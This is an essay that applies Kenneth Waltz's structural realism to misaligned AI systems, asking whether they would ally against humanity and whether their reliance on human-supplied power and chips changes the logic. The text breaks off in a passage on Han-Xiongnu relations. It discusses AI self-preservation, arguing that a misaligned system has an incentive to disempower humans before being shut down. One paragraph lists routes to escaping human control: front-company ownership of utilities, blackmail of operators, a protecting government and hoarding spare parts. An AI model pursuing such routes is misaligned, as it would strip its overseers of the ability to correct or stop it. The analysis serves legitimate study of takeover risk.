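# Whether humans and AI systems are "like units" in Waltz's sense, and what their dependence on each other implies

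## Waltz's theory and the question it raises about AI

Structural realism, or neorealism, is a theory of international politics that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz traced war and rivalry to the absence of a government above states, whereas many earlier realists had traced them to human nature or the ambitions of particular rulers. Without such a government, each state has to look after its own survival, whatever its constitution and whoever leads it. This led Waltz to the theory's best-known prediction, that states tend to line up against whichever power threatens to dominate them.

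Similar reasoning might apply to misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers and users do not want. If several such systems existed while people were still the stronger party, the systems might band together against people, much as weaker states band together against a strong one. But Waltz was writing about units that all do the same jobs for themselves, and it is far from clear that humans and AI systems are such units. States more or less police, feed and defend themselves, whereas AI systems depend on people for electricity and machines.

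### The three parts of a political structure

Waltz defines the structure of a political system by its ordering principle, the functions of its units and the distribution of capabilities among them.

The ordering principle is how the parts relate to one another. In a hierarchy, some parties have the right to command and others the duty to obey, as a ministry obeys a cabinet. In anarchy, no party has the right to command another, and no authority above them can enforce rules. Anarchy in this sense does not mean chaos, since trade, treaties and long stretches of peace all occur under it.

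The functions of the units are the tasks each one performs. In the United States, Congress makes laws, the courts decide cases and the president runs the executive branch, and none of them could govern alone. Political scientists call this division of tasks among parts that rely on one another functional differentiation. Finally, the distribution of capabilities is how power is spread across the units. In international politics, that mostly means how many great powers there are.

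Waltz describes a domestic political system by its ordering principle, the functions of its units and the distribution of capabilities among them. For international politics he drops the functions, because he thinks they do not vary. Every state makes and enforces laws, raises taxes and provides for its defense. Luxembourg and the United States have to do nearly the same things, though they differ enormously in how well they can do them. Waltz therefore calls states "like units." Functions that are the same everywhere cannot explain why one international system differs from another, so his definition of international structure keeps only anarchy and the distribution of capabilities.

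Waltz omits functional differentiation because he holds that states remain like units for as long as anarchy lasts. On this view, their likeness is an effect of anarchy and not merely a convenient assumption. Scholars still argue over this step, and *Systems, Relations, and the Structures of International Societies* has a chapter on functional differentiation and the distribution of capabilities.

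### Anarchy, self-help and balancing

In 1898 a small French expedition and a larger British-led force met at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and the two countries came close to war over control of the region. They had been rivals for most of the century. No court could rule on their claims and enforce the ruling, which is what anarchy means in practice. Each government could count only on its own troops and ships. Waltz calls this condition self-help, meaning that each state has to provide for its own survival because nobody else will reliably do it.

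France withdrew. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz takes up the political scientist Christopher Layne's explanation that Britain and France could hardly risk fighting each other while Germany threatened them both. Over the next sixteen years Britain built battleships against the German fleet, France lengthened its military service, and the two countries settled their colonial quarrels. In 1914 they fought Germany side by side. This is balancing, in both of the forms that Waltz describes for a world of several great powers, a state's own internal efforts and its alliances with others. The alliance owed little to friendship and did not end the anarchy between its members, since under anarchy no state can be sure, as Waltz puts it, that "today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy."

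A weaker state could also join the stronger side and hope for a share of the winnings. Political scientists call this bandwagoning. Waltz expects states with a free choice to balance more often than they bandwagon, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them.

Waltz borrows the logic from economics. Firms create a market without planning to, by each trying to make money, and the market then constrains them all. A firm that charges too much or falls behind its competitors loses customers and may go out of business. An economist who knows the number and size of the firms can therefore predict a good deal without knowing anything about their managers. Waltz thinks that states produce a balance of power in the same unplanned way. Careless states lose out to their competitors, and the survivors copy what works. He offers the resulting predictions as broad tendencies, not as a guide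 to what a particular government will do in a particular crisis.

That limit matters when interpreting the experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). *AI Arms and Influence* reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which AI models played the leaders of rival states. Under the same structural conditions, outcomes differed radically depending on which models were playing. In a scenario about an alliance, a match between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini escalated to a nuclear demonstration by the fifth turn. The paper treats such results as evidence against the assumption that material power determines outcomes, and they are decent evidence that current models do not base their strategy on the balance of forces alone. They are weaker evidence against Waltz, who was not predicting single crises. They are weaker still as evidence of what AI systems would do when acting for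 themselves, because the models were playing assigned roles (one spoke as "Premier Beta") and had not been through the long competition, with real failures, that makes the market analogy persuasive.

### The claim that AI systems would balance against humanity

Carried over to AI, Waltz's reasoning looks roughly like this:

1. Several misaligned AI systems exist, and their goals conflict with one another's as well as with human goals.
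2. No authority can enforce agreements among them, or between them and humans.
3. Each system has to keep running in order to achieve its goals.
4. Humanity is stronger than any one of them and could shut it down.
5. Parties in this position build up their own strength and ally against the strongest.

The conclusion is that the AI systems, however hostile to one another, would arm and ally against humanity.

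The fourth step treats humanity as a single power and the first treats the AI systems as several, and both assumptions are open to question. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model conflict between "humans" and "AIs" as a game with two players, following older work that treats whole nations as single players. They admit that this simplifies the human side. They suspect that it may not simplify the AI side, because millions of copies of one system, with identical goals and the means to coordinate, would behave as one decision-maker. If so, the AI side would be one AI trying to strengthen itself, not several forming a coalition. Humans look much less like a single player, because the governments that would have to act together already arm against each other.

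This claim is easy to confuse with another that predicts a similar alliance. The essay *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* considers AI systems that humans can no longer oversee or outwit. It compares them to colonial powers that hated each other and still cooperated in exploiting native peoples. In the essay's account, the strong can bargain with each other faster and more fully than the weak can bargain with anyone, so the weak get left out of the deal. In balancing, the weak unite because each of them fears the strong, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. AI systems also need not all end up on the same side. A comment under another copy of the essay, *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis*, suggests that partially aligned systems would gather around humanity while the misaligned ones formed a counter-coalition.

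None of the five steps refers to likeness between the parties. Waltz names only two requirements for balance-of-power politics: an anarchic order and units that wish to survive. By that list, dependence doesn't matter, and AI systems would qualify as soon as they were independent and had something to lose. But Waltz could leave likeness off the list because he had already concluded that anarchy produces it. He also reasons from great powers, which could break with the strongest among them and still exist.

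The assumption enters at the fifth step, which supposes that a weaker party can build up its own strength. France in 1913 could call up French conscripts and arm them from French factories. An AI system would need more chips and electricity, and it would have to get both from its adversary. Allies would also help it less. Britain brought a navy to its partnership with France, and France brought an army. Two AI systems might pool money or stolen passwords, but if neither had a power plant, joining forces would not give them one. Victory over the stronger party meant safety for Britain and France, but for an AI system it might mean that the servers stop.

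In Waltz's theory, specialists belong to hierarchies, where an authority enforces the bargains between them. Independent AI systems that relied on people would be specialists under anarchy, a combination Waltz did not expect to last. If it did last, the result might be division-of-labor politics, in which parties with different functions mainly trade and bargain over the terms rather than arm and ally against each other.

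None of this refutes the balancing claim. The people who keep an AI system running can also stop it, and Salib and Goldstein argue that this gives a misaligned system a strong incentive to disempower humans permanently, before its owners or their governments can turn it off. Fear drives balancing, and an AI system has reason to fear a supplier that can turn it off.

There is also an argument that humans and AI systems are not so different in function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction, because it needs the prey and the two occupy different ecological niches. But AI developers build systems to do what people do, so an invasive species may be the better comparison. This comparison seems right about jobs but less so about dependence, since an AI system can take over an accountant's work while still needing electricians.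 The argument is stronger if AI systems take over the electricians' work as well.

### Whether AI systems are actors in Waltz's sense

Today's AI systems are not independent political actors. Companies own and operate them, and decide when to change or retire them. According to Salib and Goldstein, an AI system has no legal rights or duties, and its owner may copy, modify or destroy it at will with the legal system's backing. In Waltz's terms, this relationship is a nearly absolute hierarchy.

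Salib and Goldstein also consider the realist view, but reject it for AI companies, their leaders and their users, who all live under domestic law and are not in anarchy. Yet they call the AI system's own position a "state of nature," because the law protects the owner but not the system. A system that escaped its owner's control would therefore be in a one-sided anarchy, where humans would have courts and police among themselves but the system would have no authority to appeal to against them.

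Power matters here as well as legal status. Salib and Goldstein class present systems as low-power, meaning that humans can reliably control them however sharply their interests conflict. Their example is GPT-4, which people could turn off instantly. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the claim of reliable control needs a fresh defense for each of the much stronger systems that have appeared since, though the ownership has not changed. At the other extreme, a system could reliably overpower humanity without allies. The balancing question concerns the wide range in between, where a system has some chance of evading human control but would still run a serious risk by fighting. The question applies only if systems act on their own goals and under nobody's command.

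Much discussion of AI and the balance of power treats states as the powers and AI as something they have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, warns that destabilizing AI developments could rupture that balance and raise the odds of great-power conflict. Waltz's theory can accommodate AI in this role fairly easily. Waltz calls nuclear weapons the greatest change of their kind in modern history, perhaps in all history, but maintains that they did not change the anarchic structure of international politics. An AI system that acted for itself would be a new kind of party rather than a new weapon, and Waltz accepts that a theory stops applying once the conditions it was built for have changed.

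In the 1970s, critics argued that a theory centered on states was outdated because multinational corporations and other organizations operated across borders. Waltz agreed that states were not the only actors, but he defined the structure by the major ones. He wrote on page 95 of the 1979 book that scholars would need a theory that denied states the central role only if non-state actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, not just a few of the minor powers.

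Waltz ranked powers by their combined score on population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. An AI system that could break into almost any computer network but ran in other people's data centers would score well on one or two of these and badly on the rest. For the theory to treat the AI systems in the balancing claim as it treats states, each must be comparable to a great power but still weaker than humanity as a whole, which is a fairly narrow range. Systems weaker than a great power might steal, bargain and conspire, as smugglers and insurgents do now, but the great powers would still set the structure of the international system.

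## Why anarchy is expected to keep states alike

If anarchy keeps its units alike, as Waltz holds, then independent AI systems that need human suppliers are temporary, and so is any trade based on that need. But *Theory of International Politics* uses "like units" in at least three senses within about ten pages, and an argument that works for one sense can fail for another.

### Three meanings of "like units"

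On pages 95 and 96, Waltz writes that calling states like units is another way of calling them sovereign. A sovereign state decides for itself how to deal with its problems, including whether to ask others for help and what commitments to accept in return. States are alike in this sense because they are politically autonomous, meaning that each makes its own decisions even when it has few good options.

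A few lines later, Waltz describes likeness in terms of what states do. He says each state duplicates the activities of the others to a considerable extent and supplies most of the food, clothing, housing and transport that its citizens use. This is an empirical claim, and it is true to different degrees of different states. It was truer of the United States in 1979 than it is of Singapore, which imports more than nine-tenths of its food.

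On page 104 Waltz adds that like units work to keep a measure of independence and "may even strive for autarchy," or self-sufficiency. Likeness in this sense is about what units are working toward, whatever they currently depend on.

Lesotho, a small country entirely surrounded by South Africa, fits some of these meanings much better than others. It has its own parliament, courts and army, so it is autonomous and duplicates the political tasks of other states. It duplicates their economic tasks far less, since most of its imports, including much of its food, come from or through South Africa. In the 1990s it built a hydroelectric plant, partly to buy less South African electricity, which is a modest case of striving for self-sufficiency.

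Waltz's theory allows for serious dependence between states, although many readers take it to describe self-sufficient ones and so think such dependence would refute it. Waltz writes on page 96 that being sovereign and being dependent are "not contradictory conditions," and that sovereign states have seldom had an easy time. In an essay on trade and investment since the late nineteenth century, he also argued that much of the European state system had been interdependent before the First World War, and that interdependence was low and probably falling in his own day. Britain and France therefore allied against Germany in the period Waltz considered more interdependent. Germany was among Britain's best customers while the two countries were racing to build battleships.

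So the fact that AI systems need electricity isn't enough to dismiss the claim about them. The pre-war case doesn't prove the claim either. Britain and Germany depended on each other for markets and materials, but neither needed the other's technicians to keep its government running day to day.

If "like" means autonomous, units under anarchy are alike almost by definition, because anarchy is the absence of anyone entitled to command them. An AI system that escaped its owner and acted on its own goals would immediately be a like unit in this sense. The claim that autonomous units will also end up doing the same tasks is much stronger and needs a causal explanation. Waltz gives one, but he moves between the two claims rather quickly, and critics such as John Ruggie, in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983), have cited medieval Europe as an order that had no central authority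 but whose units were not alike.

### A gain split two to one

The explanation starts with insecurity. Two states can both become richer by dividing work between them, but they rarely gain equally. A state that feels secure can ignore the difference, but according to Waltz, an insecure one has to ask "Who will gain more?" because the other state may use a larger gain to harm it.

Waltz gives the example of an expected gain divided two to one. Suppose that two states start with 100 units of economic capacity each, and that a trade agreement adds 20 a year to the first and 10 a year to the second. After ten years they have 300 and 200. If each spends a tenth of its capacity on its armed forces, the second state's forces have doubled from 10 to 20, while the first's have tripled from 10 to 30. The second state is richer and better armed than before the agreement, but more likely to lose a war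 with the first.

This matters even if neither state is aggressive. In Waltz's account, the states don't reach an agreement because neither can be sure what the other will want in ten years, and a government that is friendly now might fall. The second state could ask for a yearly transfer of 5 units as compensation, which would even out the gains at 15 each, so the problem sometimes lies in the terms of the agreement.

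Which ratio of gains counts as dangerous also depends on where the parties start. If the first state had begun with 200 units and the second with 100, gains of 20 and 10 would have left their relative strength unchanged, and an equal split would have favored the weaker state. "Gaining more" can mean gaining a larger amount or growing faster, and when the parties are very unequal, the one that gains the larger amount can also be the one that grows more slowly.

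Waltz finds the same caution among large firms that dominate a market. Drawing on the economist William Fellner, he considers a firm whose rival offers to pay it to withdraw from part of the market. Both could earn more that way, but if a price war broke out later, the firm that had withdrawn would have fewer customers and a smaller business, and the earlier payments might not make up for that. Firms therefore give up some profit to keep market share. If humans offered to pay an AI system to leave some activity alone, it would have a similar reason to hesitate, and so would the humans if the AI system made the offer.

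### Kansas, Washington and the fear of dependence

Waltz gives a further reason for states to hold back, which would apply even if every gain were split equally. The more a state specializes, the more it relies on others for things it needs but no longer makes, and under anarchy it has nobody to appeal to if they stop supplying them.

Inside a country, people specialize without this worry. In Waltz's example, Kansas depends on Washington for protection and regulation, and Washington depends on Kansas for beef and wheat. Either could probably learn to manage without the other, but separating would be very damaging. Kansas does not keep an army in case Missouri attacks, or build a steel industry in case Pennsylvania refuses to sell. It can concentrate on what it does well because the federal government and the courts guarantee the arrangement.

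Waltz calls this close connection between specialized parts *integration*, and keeps the word *interdependence* for relations between states. The terms are easy to mix up because, in ordinary speech, Kansas and Washington are highly interdependent. Waltz separates the terms because the same exchange has a different political meaning when no authority stands over it. If Kansas became a sovereign country, its wheat would travel on the same railways to the same customers, but its government would start to ask who controlled the railways, how many months of fuel it had in store and whether it ought to have an army. Interdependence in Waltz's sense leaves states loosely connected, because concerns about these things lead them to specialize far less than would make them richest.

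An AI system in a commercial data center, like Kansas, currently operates under a government. The company that runs it, the utility that powers it and the firm that makes its chips all specialize heavily, and they rely on contracts that courts enforce. If the system escaped its owner's control, it would have the same physical needs, but no court would order anyone to meet them.

According to Waltz, dependent states try to control what they depend on, reduce their dependence on it, or do both. He thinks this explains a good deal of what states do, including imperial expansion and efforts at self-sufficiency.

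Both responses appear in the history of oil. Before the First World War the British navy began to replace coal, which Britain had in abundance, with oil, which it had to import. In 1914 the government bought a controlling share of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, and Britain spent much of the next forty years protecting its position in Iran. France, which had been making a large part of its electricity from imported oil, took the other course after the oil shock of 1973. It built enough nuclear reactors to supply about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990. France imported much of the uranium for these reactors, but uranium is compact enough to stockpile years' worth of it, so a supplier who cut it off would have less immediate power over France than the oil producers had in 1973.

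The stronger party may have the same worry. South Africa buys water from Lesotho. When South African troops entered Lesotho in 1998 during a political crisis, one of the first places they seized was the Katse Dam, which holds much of that water. Lesotho could not do the same to the power stations on the South African side.

### Competition and imitation

Fear explains why a state would avoid specializing. In Waltz's last mechanism, competition, survivors copy what works, so states would come to resemble each other even if some of them weren't afraid. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the main continental powers and Japan imitated its system of military staffs. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz attributes to their position outside the immediate arena of competition.

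This mechanism seems weaker than the others. Selection works quickly when failures disappear, as bankrupt firms do, but Waltz notes on page 95 that few states die, so a badly run state can usually go on being badly run. States also copy what makes their competitors strong, which is not always self-sufficiency. The British admirals who wanted oil knew that Britain had none, but they wanted it because oil-fired ships were faster and could refuel at sea, and competition with Germany rewarded faster ships. Rivalry made a great power more dependent, and its attempt to control the supplier came afterwards.

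Competition might make units less alike, since one way to survive among similar competitors is to do something different. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, whom Waltz cites on how differences bind a society together, argued in 1893 that crowding and rivalry push people into separate trades, but only if they already belong to the same society. A town can support a shoemaker and a tailor more easily than two shoemakers who each want all the business. Without a shared society, Durkheim argued, rivals would fight or move apart. His argument gives Waltz some support because it makes a shared order the condition for specialization rather than its result.

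A party can also imitate a successful one only if it is able to do the same things. Japan could copy the Prussian staff system because it had officers to train. An AI system can copy another's software, negotiating tactics or methods of breaking into networks, but it can't imitate a human community that repairs its own power lines unless it has the means to repair them. Imitation could therefore make AI systems similar to one another well before it made them similar to people.

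### When relative gains block cooperation

Scholars have scrutinized the argument from relative gains more than any other part of this explanation. In the 1980s, those usually called neoliberal institutionalists accepted that anarchy makes cooperation difficult, but thought the main obstacle was cheating. They argued that cooperation could last if states dealt with each other repeatedly and could detect and respond to cheating, and that international institutions could help by monitoring states' behavior. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco replied that they had misunderstood the realist position. He argued that a state might refuse an agreement it fully expected both sides to keep, because it expected the other to gain more.

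Grieco put this in a short formula. Let *V* be a state's own gain, *W* its partner's gain and *k* its sensitivity to the gap between them. The state's utility is then

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

With Waltz's two-to-one split, the state that gets the smaller share has *V* = 1 and *W* = 2, so *U* = 1 − *k*. It accepts if *k* is below 1 and refuses if *k* is above 1. If the split is three to two, it accepts if *k* is below 2. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero but varies widely, and is much higher toward an adversary than toward a long-standing ally. So even on Grieco's account, a concern with relative gains does not always prevent cooperation.

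So it matters which relationships the evidence comes from. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) reviews ten years of the debate and notes that it focused on international political economy, with the European Union as the main test case. But France and Germany after 1950 had American protection and little reason to expect another war with each other. Their cooperation shows that *k* can be low under anarchy in Waltz's formal sense, but it is much weaker evidence about parties who think the other might destroy them.

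Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two parties, and that their effect falls off quickly as the number rises. Suppose a state judges every agreement by comparing its own gain with the average gain of all the others, and it can make a deal that brings it 1 and its partner 2. If the partner is the only other state, the first state would fall behind by 1, so it refuses. If there are three other states and the two outside the deal gain nothing, the others' average gain is two-thirds, so the first state comes out ahead by a third and accepts. It also has to consider that if it refuses, the partner may make the same deal with another state, which would leave the first state behind both of them.

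Snidal's result depends on the model's assumptions about the other parties, and under different assumptions relative gains can still block cooperation as the number of states grows. Still, the basic point is sound, so it matters how we count the parties in a confrontation between humans and AI systems. If a united humanity faced one AI system, or millions of copies acting as one, the two-party case would apply and relative gains would obstruct cooperation most. With several AI systems and several rival governments, a government that turned down a useful bargain might only leave it for a competitor.

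Robert Powell, also in 1991, looked more closely at why states would care about relative gains. In his model, states care only about how much they themselves end up with. They worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could profitably use it to attack them, which depends on the cost of fighting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide a territory worth 100 equally between them. A trade agreement would bring the first state 4 and the second 2. It would also let the first state buy enough arms to raise its chance of winning a war for the whole territory from 50 to 55 percent. If a war would do damage of 10 to each side, the first state could expect 45 from fighting. It already has 50, so it doesn't attack, and the second state keeps its gain of 2. If a war would do damage of only 1 to each side, the first state could expect 54. The second state would have to give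 up at least 4 to prevent an attack, which is more than it would gain from the agreement, so it refuses to sign. The gains from trade and the second state's preferences are the same in both cases.

Powell's account seems to me the best of the three, because it explains why states worry about relative gains, while Grieco's *k* only measures how much they do. It also fits Waltz better than one might expect. Waltz wrote that large gains for both sides won't produce cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities," so the obstacle already depends on that fear. He also says that nuclear weapons decisively changed how some states provide for their security. In Powell's model, nuclear weapons would amount to a very large rise in the cost of fighting, which should reduce the worry about relative gains even though anarchy stays the same.

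An AI system that relies on human technicians may have a great deal to lose by fighting them. Its dependence could therefore make some deals easier, since the humans would have less reason to fear that it would immediately turn its gains against them. This would not hold for gains that let the system run without those technicians, because it would then have less to lose in a later fight. People could therefore see two deals with the same split quite differently. If they sell the system a year of electricity, it will need more the next year, but it won't if they sell it a power plant and the machines to maintain it.

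Some disputes over how to divide gains have nothing to do with fear of attack. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) treats agreeing on terms as a problem in its own right. If two parties expect to live with an agreement for a long time, each has more reason to hold out for better terms, even though a long future also makes cheating easier to punish. A dispute between an AI system and a utility over the price of a ten-year supply contract therefore wouldn't show that either side expected a war.

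The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects to the contrast between absolute and relative gains. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the situation on their disputed border. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, so the division was a relative matter. The post counts the goodwill that followed as a dividend from the agreement, not as part of what the two countries were dividing. This correction is useful, but Waltz's worry remains, because a state can also spend a dividend on weapons.

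Much of the field now approaches these questions through bargaining. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes a change that began in the mid-1990s, from seeing war as a pursuit of victory to seeing it as a bargaining failure that leaves everyone worse off than some available agreement would have. On this view, the trouble with the two-to-one split is that the first state cannot bind itself not to exploit its new strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. Relative gains still matter, but only where they change what a state could get away with later.

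### What follows for a unit that starts out dependent

This debate weakens one of Waltz's reasons for expecting states to stay alike, but it leaves the fear of dependence largely intact. A state may not mind its supplier getting richer, and may be confident the supplier will never invade, but still not want the supplier to be able to cut off its electricity.

Suppose that a unit under anarchy relies on others for nearly everything from the start. On Waltz's reasoning, it will try to control its suppliers or become independent of them. For a misaligned AI system, control might mean owning a utility through a front company, blackmailing the people who run it, or finding a government willing to protect the system. Independence might mean hoarding spare parts, learning to run on fewer chips or, eventually, acquiring machines that could do the work of human technicians. The human suppliers would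 likewise have reasons to keep the system dependent on them and to avoid depending on it.

If either side succeeds, the combination of anarchy and specialization ends. An AI system that could meet its own needs would be much more like a state, and the usual balancing argument would apply to it more fully. If the system instead controlled its suppliers, or they gained secure control of it, the parties would still do different work, but one side would give the other orders. In Waltz's terms, both of these arrangements are hierarchies, where specialization is no longer a puzzle.

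The theory predicts that states will be under pressure to stay alike, but not how quickly they will respond to it. Waltz also limits the prediction to states that can resist dependence. He writes on page 106 that the cost of resisting is excessively high for small and poorly endowed states, and that some of them may not try. In January 1986 South Africa all but closed its border with Lesotho, and within three weeks the Lesotho army had overthrown the government. Lesotho had about as strong an incentive to become self-sufficient as a country could have, but forty years later it still relies heavily on South Africa.

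Britain before 1914 may be a better comparison for an AI system than Lesotho, since an AI system could be highly capable in some respects while lacking nearly everything in others. Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat and could not cheaply have grown that much more at home, but it had the strongest navy in the world, so it protected the sea routes. Waltz doesn't say which response a dependent state will choose, but the choice presumably depends on which takes fewer resources. A party that is good at influencing others and bad at making things would therefore tend to try to control what it depends on.

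Waltz's argument also leaves a gap when applied to AI systems, because it mainly explains why units that can already look after themselves avoid giving that up. A country that grows its own food can decline to import more. A unit that has never been able to support itself must first build the capacity, probably with materials and labor bought from the people it wants to stop needing, who can see what it is buying. The theory explains why such a unit would want to become self-sufficient, but not how it could. In the meantime the unit also has a reason to trade, since selling its services may be the only way to pay for the generators and spare parts it needs to become self-sufficient.

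## Anarchic systems whose members performed different functions

Waltz expects units under anarchy to end up doing much the same tasks. In some anarchies, however, units kept doing different tasks, sometimes for centuries, and several scholars think the theory should be revised to account for them. These cases are also the closest thing to evidence about how unlike parties treat each other when nobody can enforce a bargain between them.

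### Popes, cities and emperors

In 1167, cities in northern Italy formed the Lombard League against Emperor Frederick Barbarossa, who wanted to tax them and choose their officials. Pope Alexander III, who had his own quarrel with Frederick, sided with them. The cities had walls, money and infantry. Alexander had few soldiers, but he could excommunicate Frederick and release his subjects from their oaths of loyalty, as he had done in 1160. The League defeated Frederick at Legnano in 1176. Frederick made peace with the pope in 1177 and with the cities in 1183.

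This looks a lot like balancing, although the allies were a church and a group of towns. Their differences even made the alliance more useful, because each supplied something the other could not. An AI system might likewise gain more from a friendly government than from another AI system.

In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, Ruggie bases his criticism of Waltz on medieval Europe. By Waltz's own account it was an anarchy, but its rulers did not have separate territories in the modern way. A lord usually held land on condition of service to someone else, and several lords could hold different rights over the same land. Ruggie repeats the historian Joseph Strayer's example of a king of France who writes three letters on one day, where it is hard to say which of them counts as foreign policy. One goes to the count of Flanders, who is his vassal, though an unruly one; one to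 the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the German empire who also draws a pension from the French king; and one to the king of Sicily, who rules a state of his own but belongs to the French royal house.

Later rulers claimed exclusive authority inside fixed borders, much as a landowner claims exclusive use of an estate. Ruggie thinks this was the most important change in international politics in a thousand years, and that Waltz cannot describe it because he defines the structure of the international system only by anarchy and the distribution of capabilities. Europe was an anarchy before and after the change, and a shift in the distribution of capabilities does not adequately describe it.

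Ruggie's argument is less direct evidence about humans and AI systems than it first seems. He holds that Waltz took "differentiation," a term from sociology, to mean how units differ, when it means what separates them. So two lords with overlapping claims to one valley might still perform the same functions. Two of his footnotes are more relevant. One cites Strayer on how papal claims to supreme authority provoked balancing. The other lists trade associations, commercial leagues, universities and the papacy among the bodies that people of the time accepted as political actors for some purposes.

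Scholars disagree about how well Waltz's theory fits the Middle Ages. Markus Fischer argued in 1992 that medieval lords talked about Christian unity but in practice built castles, seized land and made alliances, as Waltz would expect. Rodney Bruce Hall and Friedrich Kratochwil replied that Fischer had forced the history to fit the theory. Latham (2011), in *Theorizing Medieval Geopolitics*, also could not reconcile realist accounts with what historians had written. An essay on the website E-IR criticizes scholars for judging medieval politics by how closely it matches an ideal of feudalism that other concepts could replace. If that criticism is right, Ruggie's account of lords and vassals is probably oversimplified too.

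Either way, the period isn't evidence that unlike units live together peacefully. Its units shared a religion and large parts of their law, which Ruggie thinks held the system together. Excommunication hurt Frederick because his subjects believed in it. Humans and a misaligned AI system might share nothing comparable.

### Function, rank and Waltz's reply

Ruggie also objects that Waltz borrowed Durkheim's contrast between societies of similar parts and societies of specialized ones, but left out most of Durkheim's explanation of how one turns into the other. Durkheim thought the cause was "dynamic density," the quantity, speed and variety of people's dealings with each other. Ruggie concludes that Waltz can explain why the international system stays the same but not how it might change.

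In *Differentiation*, Buzan and Albert (2010) reason from Durkheim that because dynamic density among states has risen, an anarchy of like units should be unstable and give way to a division of labor. If that is right, an AI system that dealt with people millions of times a day would be under pressure to specialize further, the opposite of what Waltz predicts. But they also point out that Durkheim was describing people who already shared an identity and beliefs. His mechanism may not apply to parties who share neither.

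Buzan, Jones and Little stay closer to Waltz in *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993). They restore functional differentiation to the definition of international structure, so that an anarchy can have similar or dissimilar units. They accept that competition and imitation push units to become alike, but only where the units can reach each other easily enough. This depends on what they call *interaction capacity*, the transport, communications and shared institutions that let units trade with, threaten and learn from one another. Where it is low, very different units can coexist for a long time because they put little pressure on each other.

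By this standard, humans and AI systems would have an unusual mixture of fast communication and slow transport. They can exchange threats and offers almost instantly, but moving turbines and chip-making machines still takes months. An AI system could therefore face pressure to become self-sufficient long before it could do much about it.

Donnelly (2023), in *Functional Differentiation and Distribution of Capabilities*, finds that even modern states perform different functions. Great powers manage the international system in ways that lesser powers do not. For example, five countries have permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, and each can veto a resolution authorizing a war. Waltz knew about these tasks, since he wrote that great powers are more likely "to act for the sake of the system" when there are few of them, but he still called states functionally alike.

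Waltz could answer that the managerial tasks come with power. If Brazil became as strong as the United States, it would probably take on similar work, but a pope could not become a city by growing stronger. Buzan and Albert make a related distinction between *stratificatory* differentiation, in which some units rank above others, and *functional* differentiation, in which units do different kinds of work for reasons other than rank. They argue that Waltz and his critics were mostly disputing rank, though they used the language of function.

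Donnelly (2009), in *Rethinking political structures*, had already proposed to give rank a central place and to include systems with more than one ranking, which he calls *heterarchic*. That fairly describes an AI system that could break into any bank but could not replace a blown transformer. Donnelly's great powers are weak evidence about such a system. They do more than other states, but they also feed and defend themselves, and they don't depend on smaller states to keep their governments running.

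Waltz (1986), in *Reflections on Theory of International Politics*, answered Ruggie and other critics. He agreed that structure does not determine what units do, since they can resist its pressure, and he held that large changes originate in the units. He still applied functional differentiation only to hierarchies. He thought it was enough for one theory to explain how an existing system of states constrains its members, and that explaining where such systems come from was a separate task.

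This answers the complaint about change reasonably well. An economist can explain how firms in a market set prices without explaining how markets began. Later European history also gives Waltz some support. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, nearly all of them territorial states. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns that had defeated the king of Denmark in 1370, held its last general assembly in 1669.

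The reply works less well as a defense of the claim that anarchy keeps units alike. If changes in the units can transform a system, their likeness doesn't follow from anarchy and has to be checked each time. An AI system would differ from a state because of what it runs on and how it came to exist, and Waltz's theory takes such facts about units as given. In Europe, the Hanseatic League did disappear, but only after its members had traded, bargained and fought with kings for about 400 years.

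### The Xiongnu and Han China

The Xiongnu were a confederation of mainly herding peoples who dominated what is now Mongolia from about 209 BCE. The Han dynasty took power in China a few years later. Neither had lasting authority over the other for the next century and a half, and they had very little in common as political units. The Han emperor governed through officials who taxed farmers, while the Xiongnu ruler, the *chanyu*, led tribes whose chiefs kept much of their own authority. The Han census of 2 CE recorded nearly 60 million people. A Chinese defector at the chanyu's court said that the Xiongnu had fewer people than a single Han province.

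The Xiongnu herders had horses, meat, hides and felt, but they made no silk and grew little grain. In *The Perilous Frontier* (1989), the anthropologist Thomas Barfield argues that herding alone could not support a large state on the steppe, so the Xiongnu state depended on a rich and orderly China. In his account, the chanyu, or ruler, held the confederation together by getting Chinese goods and handing them out to the chiefs. The chanyu therefore had little reason to conquer China, since he would have had to govern its farmers, and nobody would have been left to send him goods.

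In 200 BCE the first Han emperor marched north with an army that Chinese sources put at 320,000, after one of his frontier kings had defected to the Xiongnu. The Xiongnu trapped him for seven days near Pingcheng. In a treaty two years later, the Han agreed to send silk, grain and wine every year, to give the chanyu, the Xiongnu ruler, a princess in marriage, and to treat him as the emperor's equal. In return, the chanyu agreed to stop raiding.

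The raids soon resumed. In 166 BCE a force of 140,000 horsemen, by the Chinese count, burned an imperial palace and sent scouts toward the capital. The Han renewed the treaty in 162 BCE and opened border markets over the following decades. Under Emperor Jing, who reigned from 157 to 141 BCE, the markets operated, the gifts arrived, and the Chinese chronicle records only small raids.

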